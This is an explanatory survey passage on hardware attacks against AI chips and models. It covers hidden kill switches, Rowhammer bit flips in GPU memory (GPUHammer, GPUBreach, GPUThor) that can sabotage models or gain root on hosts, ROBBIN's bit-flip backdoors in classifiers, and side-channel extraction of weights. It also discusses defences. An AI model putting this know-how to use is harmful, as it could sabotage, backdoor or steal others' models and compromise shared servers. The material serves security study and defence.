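Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993, as a historical example. The government could obtain the keys to decrypt its users' messages. Researchers found flaws in the system, and the government's access made users distrust it. The chip had a publicly known backdoor rather than a kill switch, but it shows that disclosing a control does not make it secure or acceptable to buyers. Foreign customers in particular may not want a chip that the US government can influence, whatever legal limits apply.

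### What evidence exists and what inspection could add

Nobody has published evidence of a hidden kill switch in a commercial AI chip. The Chinese regulator's notice relied on unnamed experts, and Foster's remarks concern location tracking. FINN-Tro shows that a hidden switch can work in an FPGA circuit, but researchers planted that switch themselves. Nvidia's denial doesn't prove that its chips have no kill switch, since a company that had secretly installed one would probably deny it too.

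Convincing evidence of a kill switch would be a trigger that other laboratories could use to shut down their own chips, along with the circuit or code responsible. A single demonstration would prove that a shutdown mechanism exists, though it might not show whether someone created it deliberately or by mistake. Proving that no such mechanism exists is much harder.

Chinese laboratories could photograph the circuits of an H20, but the chip is large, at about 814 square millimetres. Even at the fastest pace suggested by Puschner and colleagues' tests, one microscope would need more than a year to photograph a single chip, and the H20's transistors are much smaller than those in the tests. An X-ray method developed in Switzerland and California avoids cutting the chip open, but in 2019 it could only handle chips up to 12 millimetres on a side.

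The inspectors would also have no reliable reference for the pictures, since a switch designed by Nvidia would appear in Nvidia's layout too. Without the layout, they would have to work out the purpose of billions of transistors and explain every undocumented function, many of which serve testing or repair. With the design files, they could use formal verification to search for signals that stop the chip under rare conditions. But Nvidia would have to hand over its most valuable trade secrets, and the inspectors would still need to check that the files matched the chip.

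Firmware and network traffic are easier to examine than a chip's circuits. An owner can record every connection a server makes and investigate any it cannot explain. These records would show a location check over the internet, even an encrypted one, but not a dormant shutdown circuit, which sends nothing. Disconnecting the server from outside networks blocks remote commands but does not protect against a trigger that counts operations inside the chip.

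## Flipping bits in GPU memory: GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor

A customer who shares a GPU can sabotage a model on it by using Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory that holds the model's weights. The attack requires no hidden circuit or help from the manufacturer.

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and thousands of capacitors form a row. The chip has to activate a whole row to read anything in it, and each activation makes the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. This normally does no harm, because the chip refreshes the charge in every row dozens of times a second. But if a program activates one row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak capacitor in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. Some capacitors represent a 1 when charged and others a 0, so flips occur in both directions. The program never accesses the neighbouring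 row, so the rules that stop one user from writing to another's memory do not prevent the change.

Newer memory chips track the rows with the most activations and refresh their neighbours early. The tracker has room for only a few rows, so attackers also activate decoy rows to fill it.

### One exponent bit

The harm depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and its size is

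2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

The weight 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, which is 14 in binary, and a fraction of zero, which gives 2⁻¹. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its first exponent bit, so most weights in a trained network can be damaged this way.

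If the altered weight multiplies an activation of 0.8, the product is 26,214 instead of 0.4. The neuron's other products are around 1, so they barely affect the sum, and ReLU passes the huge sum on. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies it by its own weight. A weight of 0.1 gives 2,621 and a weight of −0.2 gives −5,243, again far larger in size than all the other inputs together. The values in later layers then depend mainly on the first neuron's outgoing weights and hardly at all on the picture. As a result, the logits tend to be in the same order every time, and the network gives almost every picture the same label.

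A weight of −0.5 would have become −32,768. ReLU would have turned the neuron's negative sum into zero, so the network would have lost only that neuron's output.

Researchers described such attacks years before anyone carried them out on a graphics card. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) showed in simulations that a single flip in the first exponent bit could cut accuracy by up to 99%, and almost half of all weights were vulnerable. Weights stored as 8-bit integers have no exponent, so one flip does less harm and an attacker usually has to combine several. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) searched step by step for the most damaging bits, and *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) used a targeted chain of flips. This work concerned the memory of ordinary processors (CPUs).

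### GPUHammer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as a CPU's and refreshes its rows more often, so a simple program cannot activate a row often enough to flip bits. The attack solved this by spreading the activations over many parallel threads. On the A6000, a row needed at least 12,300 activations within one refresh period before a bit in a neighbouring row flipped.

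The attacker takes turns with the victim on the same GPU, as customers of some cloud services do, and can run ordinary programs without administrator rights. First, the attacker hammers their own memory to find weak bits. They then release the memory containing a weak bit just before the victim loads a model, so that one of the model's weights lands there. Finally, they hammer the rows beside it, which they still control, to flip the bit. The second step relies on a memory manager, common in machine-learning software, that reuses released memory immediately. The attack also requires the GPU's error correction to be off.

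Lin and colleagues searched four banks (independent sections of a memory chip) for about 30 hours each and found only eight weak bits. They tried four of these bits on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips changed a weight's first exponent bit. One of these reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other reduced it to 0.02%. None of the five models kept more than 0.12% accuracy, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. The other two flips changed fraction bits and altered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

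These figures show the worst damage in 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. But 50 attempts took only about half an hour, and on average eight were enough to destroy almost all accuracy. The attacker does not need to know any of the weights. Models with 32-bit weights escaped serious harm because none of the eight weak bits lined up with the first exponent bit in that format. A longer search would probably find one that did.

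### From GPU memory to the host

In April 2026, researchers disclosed three attacks that went much further: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge (The Hacker News, 2026). They alter the GPU's page tables rather than a model's weights. Page tables translate the addresses in a program into physical locations in memory.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that the driver at first keeps these page tables far from users' data, but places new ones among the data once the first area is full. An attacker can therefore get a table into a row with a weak bit. When the bit flips, one table entry points to a different location, 16 megabytes away in the researchers' example. The attacker arranges for another of their page tables to be there. They can then rewrite that table like ordinary data and make it point anywhere, which lets them read and change everything in the GPU's memory. Once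 the researchers knew of a suitable weak bit, the attack took less than 20 seconds on an A6000.

With this access, Lin and colleagues copied the weights of a language model from a running server, so the same flaw allows both sabotage and theft. They also recovered a secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. In another test, they removed one branch instruction from Nvidia's library for matrix calculations. The accuracy of all five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, although their weights were intact and their running time changed by less than 7%.

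A GPU can also read and write parts of the host computer's main memory. A unit called the IOMMU is supposed to restrict it to the parts it needs. GDDRHammer and GeForge can reach the rest only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. It alters the GPU's messages to its driver, which are stored in the permitted area. The driver uses a length given in a message without checking it, so it copies too much data and overwrites its own memory. An attacker who has already learned some memory addresses through a side channel can use this error to gain root access (full administrator rights) on the host.

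### GPUThor and error correction

All these attacks failed if the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) was on. Such a code stores extra check bits with the data, so that the valid patterns differ from one another in several places. In a minimal version, the chip stores 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111:

- After one flip, 0000 might become 0001. The nearest valid pattern is still 0000, so the chip can correct the error.
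- After two flips, 0011 is equally far from both patterns. The chip detects an error but can't correct it.
- After three flips, 0111 is closer to 1111. The chip "corrects" the first bit and returns a 1 instead of a 0, without noticing anything wrong.

The A6000 applies the same principle but uses less space for check data, with one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The earlier attacks produced so few flips that two almost never fell within the same 16 bytes.

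*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more bit flips than GPUHammer by hammering the target rows harder than the decoys. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs. The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer compares its most vulnerable card, an A5000, with GPUHammer's A6000. On the A6000, GPUThor produced about 7,200 times as many.

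They then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the provider that rented them the other three cards did not offer the option. In four banks, they recorded 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it corrected wrongly.

Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one error an hour, whereas CyberInsider reported a reset every two hours. At the higher rate, if each recovery took about 20 minutes, a cloud server would be down for nearly 5.5 hours a day. After 18 hours of hammering, the GPU had used up its spare rows in one bank and flagged itself as defective, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to claim a replacement under warranty.

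The errors also led to root access on the host in two ways. After the triple flip, the GPU kept running normally, and GPUBreach's method worked with both ECC and the IOMMU on. After a double flip, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, which left enough time for the attack because it needed less than one millisecond. This second attack worked only with the IOMMU off.

| Attack | ECC | IOMMU | Furthest result |
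|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Off | Not relevant | Destroys a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer, GeForge | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Root access on the host |
| GPUThor, double flip | On | Off | Root access on the host |
| GPUThor, triple flip | On | On | Root access on the host |

### From 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that GPUThor cut the time for a complete attack from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. The paper gives both figures, but for an A6000 with ECC off. Finding a suitable weak bit alone took over 20 hours with GPUHammer's hammering method and 0.3 minutes with GPUThor's. On the A5000, where weak bits are common, the older method needed only 6.9 minutes and GPUThor's needed 0.6 minutes.

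The figures may also leave out the last step, gaining root on the host. The paper calls the timed attack "privilege escalation" and describes it as tampering with page tables. The attack's final stage took 0.3 minutes, about as long as GPUBreach needed just to take over the GPU's memory.

With ECC on, preparation took about four days because the attackers had to find bits that would flip together without triggering the errors that make the GPU retire a row. The attack then took less than two minutes. Someone who rents the same machine for a month would have enough time for both.

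### Which GPUs are vulnerable

GPUThor flipped bits on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. All four belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, from 2020 and 2021, and use GDDR6 memory. GPUThor gained root access despite ECC on the A6000, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

The same method produced no flips on the laptop RTX 3080, the A10, the L4, the L40 or workstation cards of the newer Ada generation, although these also have GDDR6. It also produced none on the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X, or on the A30, a data-centre card with stacked HBM2 memory. GPUHammer had earlier failed on the A100, which has the related HBM2e. These cards may have better protection inside the memory, or may need a different hammering method. The A6000 also looked fairly robust at first, when GPUHammer found only eight weak bits. In a security notice cited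 in the GPUBreach paper, Nvidia suggests that several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected, but none of these experiments produced a flip on either.

### ROBBIN

Destroying a model's accuracy takes one flip in roughly the right place. A backdoor is much harder to plant, because the model has to keep working on ordinary inputs. Earlier researchers calculated which bits to change and assumed that Rowhammer could flip them. For a small classifier, ResNet-20, an attack called TBT needed 84 particular flips, a later one called ProFlip needed 12, and OneFlip needed only one. But in a typical memory chip only about 0.05% of the bits can flip, and hammering also flips other bits nearby. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OneFlip on three memory modules. On the most vulnerable module, its success rate with ResNet-20 was 66.7%, and the model's accuracy on clean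 pictures fell to 64.2%.

ROBBIN reverses the order, so the attacker first maps every bit that flips in the victim's memory and then decides which part of the model to put where. The attacker uses a gradient to calculate how much each possible flip would push pictures with the trigger towards the attacker's class. For each piece of the model, the attacker picks the 20 most promising places in memory, simulates all the flips there, including unwanted ones, and keeps the best place that leaves the model accurate enough. The attacker continues until the backdoor works often enough, then steers the model's data into the chosen places and hammers them.

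The backdoor worked at least about 90% of the time on all three modules. In ResNet-20 with 8-bit weights, this took 70 to 86 bit flips, and average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.4%. VGG-16, a larger classifier, needed 201 to 434 flips but lost only about two points of accuracy. In a test with ResNet-50 and 1,000 classes, the success rate was 97.7% and accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

Part of the attack's success comes from the trigger, a specially designed patch covering about a tenth of the picture. On ResNet-20, the patch fooled even the unaltered model in 62% of cases with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. On the module where Roy and colleagues made this comparison, the bit flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

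Compared with GPUHammer, ROBBIN requires more of the attacker, who has to know the model's weights, map the victim's memory in advance and control where many pieces of data sit in memory at once. Its experiments used ordinary DDR4 memory attached to a CPU, not a GPU. Like the live Trojan attack of 2020, ROBBIN never changes the model file, so an investigator who reloads the file from disk to scan it gets a clean copy.

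### ECC and Nvidia's advice

After GPUHammer, Nvidia told customers to turn on ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from the Volta generation to Blackwell. The advice was sound at the time and would also have stopped GPUBreach. But on an A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, and the GPUBreach researchers found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

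GPUThor made this advice insufficient, and Nvidia published new guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that shares computers among scientists, customers should still use ECC, but together with the IOMMU and not as a complete solution. Nvidia also recommends using data-centre products where security matters most, reviewing who shares each GPU, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem.

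The IOMMU is worth turning on because it blocks the double-flip route to the host. It did not block the triple-flip route, but that route depended on a single suitable error in four banks and on the driver failing to check messages from the GPU. Monitoring should also help, because an attacker who hammers for days causes many corrected errors. However, Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's counter largely stops after a few thousand of them, and that a triple flip does not cause the GPU to replace a row, which an administrator might otherwise notice. ECC that corrects more errors would make the attack harder, but it would use more memory and reduce speed.

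### Isolation and checksums

Rowhammer only affects nearby rows, so keeping users' data apart protects users from each other. Some Nvidia GPUs can divide their memory so that no two customers share a bank, which would prevent GPUHammer's attack on another customer's model. Lin and colleagues list as an open question whether this would stop GPUBreach, in which attackers corrupt their own page tables. They suggest that the driver should always store page tables away from users' data.

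An operator could also keep a model out of memory pages with weak bits. When Roy and colleagues did this on one module, ResNet-20 returned to 91% accuracy and the patch had no more effect than it did without the backdoor. The amount of memory left unused depends on the module, since between 7.1% and 60.9% of the pages on the three they tested had weak bits. Avoiding only the worst pages would leave more memory usable, but an attacker might adapt.

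A weight checksum is a number computed from all the weights when the model loads. The operator recomputes it from time to time, and a different result shows that the weights have changed. A simple sum would reveal GPUHammer's jump from 0.5 to 32,768, but two flips could cancel each other out, so a cryptographic hash is safer. Either would also detect ROBBIN if it is computed from the copy in memory, not the file on disk. The operator can then reload the clean file, but the model may have given wrong answers since the last check. Checking more often shortens that period but takes time away from the model's work.

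A checksum of the weights doesn't detect GPUBreach's altered matrix library, because the weights stay the same. An attacker who controls all the GPU's memory could also change a checksum stored there, as could privileged software that rewrites the weights. The reference checksum and the program that checks the weights against it therefore both need to be out of the attacker's reach. To catch changes to the page tables, Lin and colleagues recommend building a cryptographic check into the hardware, so that the GPU would reject an altered entry before using it.

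## Reading weights from a small chip's emissions: CSI NN

GPUBreach stole a model's weights by taking over the memory that held them. An attacker with a probe can recover weights from a microcontroller while it runs normally, because the chip's power use depends on the numbers it processes.

### Why power use depends on the data

A chip represents each bit as a voltage, high for 1 and low for 0. Raising a wire from low to high takes a small electric charge, while leaving it low takes almost none. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) explains that in microcontrollers, the wires that carry data to and from memory return to zero before every instruction. The charge needed for the next number therefore grows with the number of ones in its binary form, called its Hamming weight. For example, moving the number 15 (1111 in binary, with a Hamming weight of 4) takes more power than moving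 16 (10000, with a Hamming weight of 1).

Other chips don't clear the old value first. Their power use depends on the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between the old value and the new one. Going from 15 (01111) to 16 (10000) changes all five bits. In both kinds of chip, the changing current also creates an electromagnetic field, so a probe held over the chip picks up much the same information as a meter on its power supply.

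### Guessing a weight from four readings

In correlation analysis, the attacker feeds the chip known inputs, which it multiplies by a secret weight. For every possible weight, the attacker calculates the products and predicts their Hamming weights. The best guess is the weight whose predictions rise and fall most closely with the traces. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely they do so:

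r = Σ(h_i − h̄)(t_i − t̄) / √(Σ(h_i − h̄)² × Σ(t_i − t̄)²)

Here h_i is the predicted Hamming weight for input i, t_i is the reading, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. A value of 1 means the readings follow the predictions perfectly, and a value near 0 means the two are unrelated.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The table gives each product in binary, followed by its number of ones:

| Input | Reading | If the weight is 3 | If the weight is 5 | If the weight is 6 |
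|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 11 → 2 | 101 → 2 | 110 → 2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1001 → 2 | 1111 → 4 | 10010 → 2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1111 → 4 | 11001 → 3 | 11110 → 4 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 10101 → 3 | 100011 → 3 | 101010 → 3 |
| Correlation | | 0.997 | −0.05 | 0.997 |

Weight 3 fits almost perfectly, and weight 5 doesn't fit at all. But weight 6 leads to exactly the same predictions as weight 3, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. More readings of the same multiplication would not distinguish weight 3 from weight 6.

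Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, encountered this problem on an FPGA with three multiply-accumulate units in a column. After 100,000 traces, the correct value of the first 8-bit weight still ranked only about 50th among the guesses. They solved it by looking at the next step, in which the chip adds a second product. If the first input and the second product are both 1, a first weight of 3 gives a sum of 4 (100 in binary, with a single one), whereas a first weight of 6 gives 7 (111, with three). They kept the 50 best guesses for the first weight, found the best second and third weights for each, and chose the set with the highest correlation. This recovered all three weights from 20,000 traces.

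A grid of nine units was harder to attack because neighbouring columns process the same inputs at the same time, which mixes their signals. After 460,000 traces, the researchers had recovered only one column of three. They then assumed that the attacker had an identical device and could choose its weights. They used it to measure the power use of the column they already knew, subtracted that from the target's traces and moved on to the next column. This recovered all nine weights from 40,000 traces of the target, plus reference traces from the second device.

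### From one weight to a whole network

CSI NN applied correlation analysis to complete networks on two microcontrollers, the 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. Batina and colleagues opened the chips' packages, held a small electromagnetic probe over the chips and recorded traces while the networks ran. The paper assumes an attacker who has a copy of the product and can feed it inputs, but doesn't know the network's architecture or training data. It also assumes that the manufacturer has blocked direct reading of the chip's memory.

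In a single trace, each neuron appears as a row of similar multiplications followed by a different pattern for the activation function, so the attacker can count the neurons by eye. The boundaries between layers are less clear. To tell whether a neuron belongs to the current layer or the next, the researchers ran the correlation twice, once with the current layer's inputs and once with the outputs of the neurons they had already recovered. The wrong assumption gives a lower correlation.

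An attacker can identify the activation function from its running time. ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, while softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, took 814. Tanh and sigmoid had similar averages of 185 and 189 microseconds, but their shortest times were 52 and 152.

To recover the weights, the attacker needs a separate correlation for each byte, because the 8-bit chip stores a 32-bit floating-point product as four bytes. Batina and colleagues tried weights between −5 and 5 and used about 1,000 traces. In one case, the best guess was 0.890625 when the true weight was 0.89. An error like that hardly changes a neural network, though it would make a cryptographic key useless.

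Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights and activation function, they can calculate its outputs for every input. These outputs are the known inputs for an attack on the second layer, which can reuse the same traces. The attacker continues in this way to the last layer.

The Cortex-M3 gave a weaker signal and needed about twice as many measurements, which added roughly 20 seconds. On this chip, the researchers copied three trained networks:

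| Network | Original accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, four hidden layers of 200 neurons | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Analysis of cryptographic chips, four smaller hidden layers | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, three convolution layers and one fully connected layer | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The digit network has about 279,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. The average error in the recovered weights was 0.0025. The CIFAR-10 network used 8-bit numbers, and the researchers needed 10,000 to 50,000 traces to tell a correct weight from wrong ones, depending on which stored result they measured.

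An earlier version of the work, *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), also described how an attacker who already knows the network can recover a private input from a single trace. The first layer multiplies each input by many known weights, so one run contains many multiplications of the same unknown number, and the attacker can use these in place of many separate traces.

### Leaky Nets

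Correlation analysis requires a fairly clean signal and a lot of calculation. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) describe a simpler attack that relies mainly on running times. They tested it on the ATmega328P, an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip. On all three, ReLU took a different number of clock cycles for positive sums than for negative ones.

The attacker sets every input except one to zero and raises that one, x, from 0 to 255. When ReLU's running time changes, the neuron's sum, x × w + b, has just crossed zero, so the weight w is about −b/x, where b is the bias.

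In the paper's example, the bias b is 108. A weight of −3 makes the sum cross zero when the input reaches 36, and a weight of −7 when it reaches 16. The attacker sees only these crossing points, but because the weights are small whole numbers, a few of them are usually enough to work out the bias and then the weights. A weight with the same sign as the bias can't make the sum cross zero by itself, so the attacker first uses an input with a known weight to push the sum to the other side of zero.

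With floating-point weights, the time each multiplication takes also reveals the weight's fraction. The attacker recovers the weights only up to a common factor, but this factor doesn't change which class has the highest logit. In a two-layer network for MNIST digits, Maji and colleagues recovered whole-number weights exactly and floating-point weights with an error below 1%.

They also recovered inputs, which in a fitness tracker could be the wearer's heart signal. The ATmega328P takes longer to convert some whole numbers to floating point than others, which reveals the exponent, and the multiplication times reveal the fraction. Some programs divide each pixel by 255 first, and each 1 bit in the result causes an extra subtraction that appears as a double peak in the power trace. Both methods reproduced the test pictures exactly. On the Cortex-M0+, only the division leaked enough to be useful.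 Neither method worked well on the RISC-V chip, because its divider always takes 32 cycles and its number conversion also takes constant time.

### The price of constant-time code

Maji and colleagues rewrote the operations so that their running time no longer depended on the data. They gave all the weights in a layer a common exponent, which let the chip use whole-number arithmetic. They also replaced ReLU's comparison with a mask, a row of bits that are all ones for a positive sum and all zeros for a negative one. Combining the sum with the mask keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero.

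| Chip | Cycles for 25 multiply-accumulate operations, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P | 6,828 | 8,541 |
| Cortex-M0+ | 8,406 | 2,258 |
| RISC-V | 7,530 | 209 |

The protected code ran 25% slower on the ATmega328P but much faster on the other two chips. Those chips can multiply 32-bit whole numbers in hardware, but had been doing floating-point arithmetic in software. The weights also took up a quarter less memory.

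Code that runs in constant time can still vary in its power use. When Maji and colleagues tried correlation analysis on their new multiplication, they still recovered the weight's sign and size. The new ReLU leaked too, because a mask of all ones has a much higher Hamming weight than a mask of all zeros. About 25 measurements were enough to detect a difference between positive and negative sums.

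### Combining emissions with mathematics

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2026) builds a different kind of attack on this leak in the constant-time ReLU. The attacker uses the traces only to tell whether a neuron is active, then works out the weights geometrically instead of reading them from the traces.

An input is a critical point of a neuron if it makes the neuron's sum exactly zero. For a neuron with two inputs, this means that

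w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0

Suppose the attacker finds that (4, 0) and (0, 2) are critical points. Then b = −4w₁ and b = −2w₂, so w₁, w₂ and b are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −4. The attacker needs the sign of their common factor but not its size, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, and the attacker can correct for that in the next layer.

Researchers had already extracted networks using only their outputs, by searching for critical points, the inputs at which a neuron switches on. Most of these methods need very precise confidence scores. One needs only the predicted class, but it works only on networks whose layers are all fully connected. Many image classifiers have pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations and can hide critical points.

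That moment is directly visible in a trace. Coqueret and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the traces of ReLU operations into two groups, without knowing at first which group meant "active". They then took one input from each group and tested the point halfway between them, repeating this to get close to the critical point. Twenty steps reduce the distance between the two inputs by a factor of about a million. The method doesn't work for the last layer, which normally has no ReLU, so they trained a substitute for it on the model's outputs for random inputs.

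The researchers measured success by fidelity, the share of inputs for which the copy and the original give the same answer. This is a stricter test than comparing accuracies, since two networks can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Fidelity was 93.2% for a fully connected network with 1.7 million weights and 88.4% for a shortened version of MobileNet, an image classifier for small devices. The researchers also used the copies to design slightly altered inputs meant to mislead the original, and at least 95.8% of these inputs succeeded.

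### Why deep networks are harder

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues argue that correlation analysis is much less suited to neural networks than earlier results suggest. They object that most attacks had recovered weights only from the first layers, or had assumed that the attacker already knew all the earlier weights correctly. Batina, the first author of CSI NN, is a co-author of the paper.

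To separate the basic difficulties from those of measurement, the researchers simulated an attacker who knows the architecture and sees the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every intermediate result. Recovering a key of AES, a standard cipher, takes fewer than ten such perfect traces. Even 150,000 did not reveal all the exact weights of the main test network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 half-precision (16-bit floating-point) weights.

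One reason is that a cipher scrambles its data, while a classifier discards whatever doesn't help decide the class. The values in its deeper layers therefore vary less, and correlation analysis depends on that variation. If an activation is zero for every picture, an attacker can't use it to recover the weight that multiplies it. Qaiss and colleagues got much better results with real photographs than with the random inputs common in earlier attacks, because photographs produce more variation in the deep layers. Untrained networks with random weights, another common target, were poor substitutes for trained ones. Their activations either exceeded the largest number the format can hold or shrank towards zero, and every weight recovered from the fourth or fifth convolution layer onward was wrong.

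Rounding is another reason. Half-precision numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078125 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the next product is 0.001 or 0.003, the chip stores 8 either way, so the two products leave identical traces. The attacker usually has to distinguish a weight from the nearest other value the number format can represent. These two values gave the same result for about 25% of inputs for the first weight in a sum, about 50% for the second, and close to 100% towards the end of a long sum.

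The sign of a weight can also be hard to recover. If all inputs to a neuron are positive or zero, as they are directly after ReLU, reversing the signs of all its weights changes only the sign bit of each non-zero sum. Every predicted Hamming weight then shifts by the same amount, which doesn't affect Pearson's correlation because the formula subtracts the average. Inputs of zero make a tiny difference, but any realistic noise would hide it, since the correlation between the predictions for the original and reversed signs stayed above 0.998.

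### An approximate copy

A thief rarely needs every bit. Rounding and ReLU also remove many small errors before they can affect the answer, so an approximate copy can work as well as the original. These are the numbers of noise-free traces that the simulated attacks needed for a copy as accurate as the original:

| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
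| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The figures are for Hamming distance. With Hamming weight, the smallest network needed 20,000 traces instead of 5,000.

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so the difference between them comes mainly from depth. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth, although three networks are weak evidence for a general rule. The attack on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost over $5,000, and still failed in the second-to-last layer.

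Earlier attacks had measured each convolution filter at one fixed position in the image. For each weight, the researchers instead chose the position where its input varied most. Their attack on VGG-11 succeeded only with this change.

With realistic noise, the attack failed much earlier. The researchers estimated the noise from an experiment on an edge GPU and simulated 12.24 million traces of EfficientNet-B0, a trained image classifier. They recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second layer's.

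A partial theft can still help the attacker. They can tell where the recovery fails, because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. They can then keep the layers before that point and train new ones after it, which takes less data than training the whole network from scratch.

### Which earlier results still stand

Qaiss and colleagues list CSI NN among the attacks that recovered only a few weights, but the 2019 paper reports accurate copies of whole trained networks. Its results are compatible with the new simulations because the copied networks had at most five layers with weights, the copies were approximate, and microcontrollers give a cleaner signal than the GPU used to estimate the noise.

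CSI NN's claim that the attack has no limit on the number of layers, because the effort grows in proportion to the network's size, no longer holds. The number of calculations may grow that way, but the number of traces needed rises much faster with depth. Batina and colleagues also suggested that real-valued weights can be easier to attack than cryptographic keys because small errors do little harm. This tolerance does help the thief, but even an approximate copy of the eight-layer network took hundreds of times as many perfect traces as recovering an AES key.

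The argument about rounding doesn't apply to networks that use whole numbers, such as the CIFAR-10 network in CSI NN and the FPGA design that Li and colleagues attacked. Qaiss and colleagues leave such networks for future work. The loss of variety in deep layers would probably affect these networks too. The FPGA experiment recovered only nine weights, so it provides little evidence about how well the attack would work on deep layers.

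The criticism applies less to Leaky Nets and the attack by Coqueret and colleagues, because they detect when a neuron switches on and off instead of correlating traces with products. But both also require controlling neurons deep in the network, and some neurons almost never switch. Leaky Nets tested its recovery on a network with only two layers. The new results weaken claims about GPUs the most, since half-precision arithmetic is common there and the signal is noisy.

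### Noise, shuffling and masking

A defender can add noise, for example with a circuit that switches at random. In the simulations, noise with a standard deviation equivalent to four bits raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000. With eight bits, the attack took about 400,000 traces, and with 16 bits, 800,000 were not enough. But an attacker who can repeat the same input can reduce the noise by averaging the traces, and 16 repetitions cut it to a quarter. The extra circuit also uses power, a drawback in a battery-powered device.

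Shuffling randomly changes the order of the multiplications in every run. In a layer with 50 neurons, a particular neuron's multiplication happens at the expected moment in only about one trace in 50, so the correlation falls to about a fiftieth. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so an attack that took 1,000 traces would take about 2.5 million. At one second per trace, roughly the pace of one CSI NN experiment, that is 29 days. An attacker who adds up the signal from all 50 moments would need only about 50,000 traces. Shuffling adds no multiplications, but it requires a good source of random numbers.

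Masking hides the weight itself by splitting it into two random parts, which the chip processes separately. In 8-bit arithmetic, where numbers start again from 0 after 255, a weight of 3 could be 200 + 59 in one run and 17 + 242 in the next. For an input of 5, the parts 200 and 59 give products of 232 and 39, whose sum is 15, the same as 3 × 5. Each part by itself is random, so its Hamming weight is unrelated to the real weight. The attacker has to combine the leaks from both parts to learn anything, which takes many more traces.

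Each masked multiplication in this scheme requires at least two ordinary multiplications and a new random number. ReLU is more difficult because neither part alone shows whether their sum is positive, and the chip must determine this without combining them. Batina and colleagues expected masking to slow a network substantially and warned that random-number generators take up space on the chip, but they did not measure either effect. In mid-2021, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* found no published attack on a network with side-channel protection, so such defences had not yet been tested against a determined attacker.

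## Reading models from commercial accelerators: TPUXtract, BarraCUDA and Kraken

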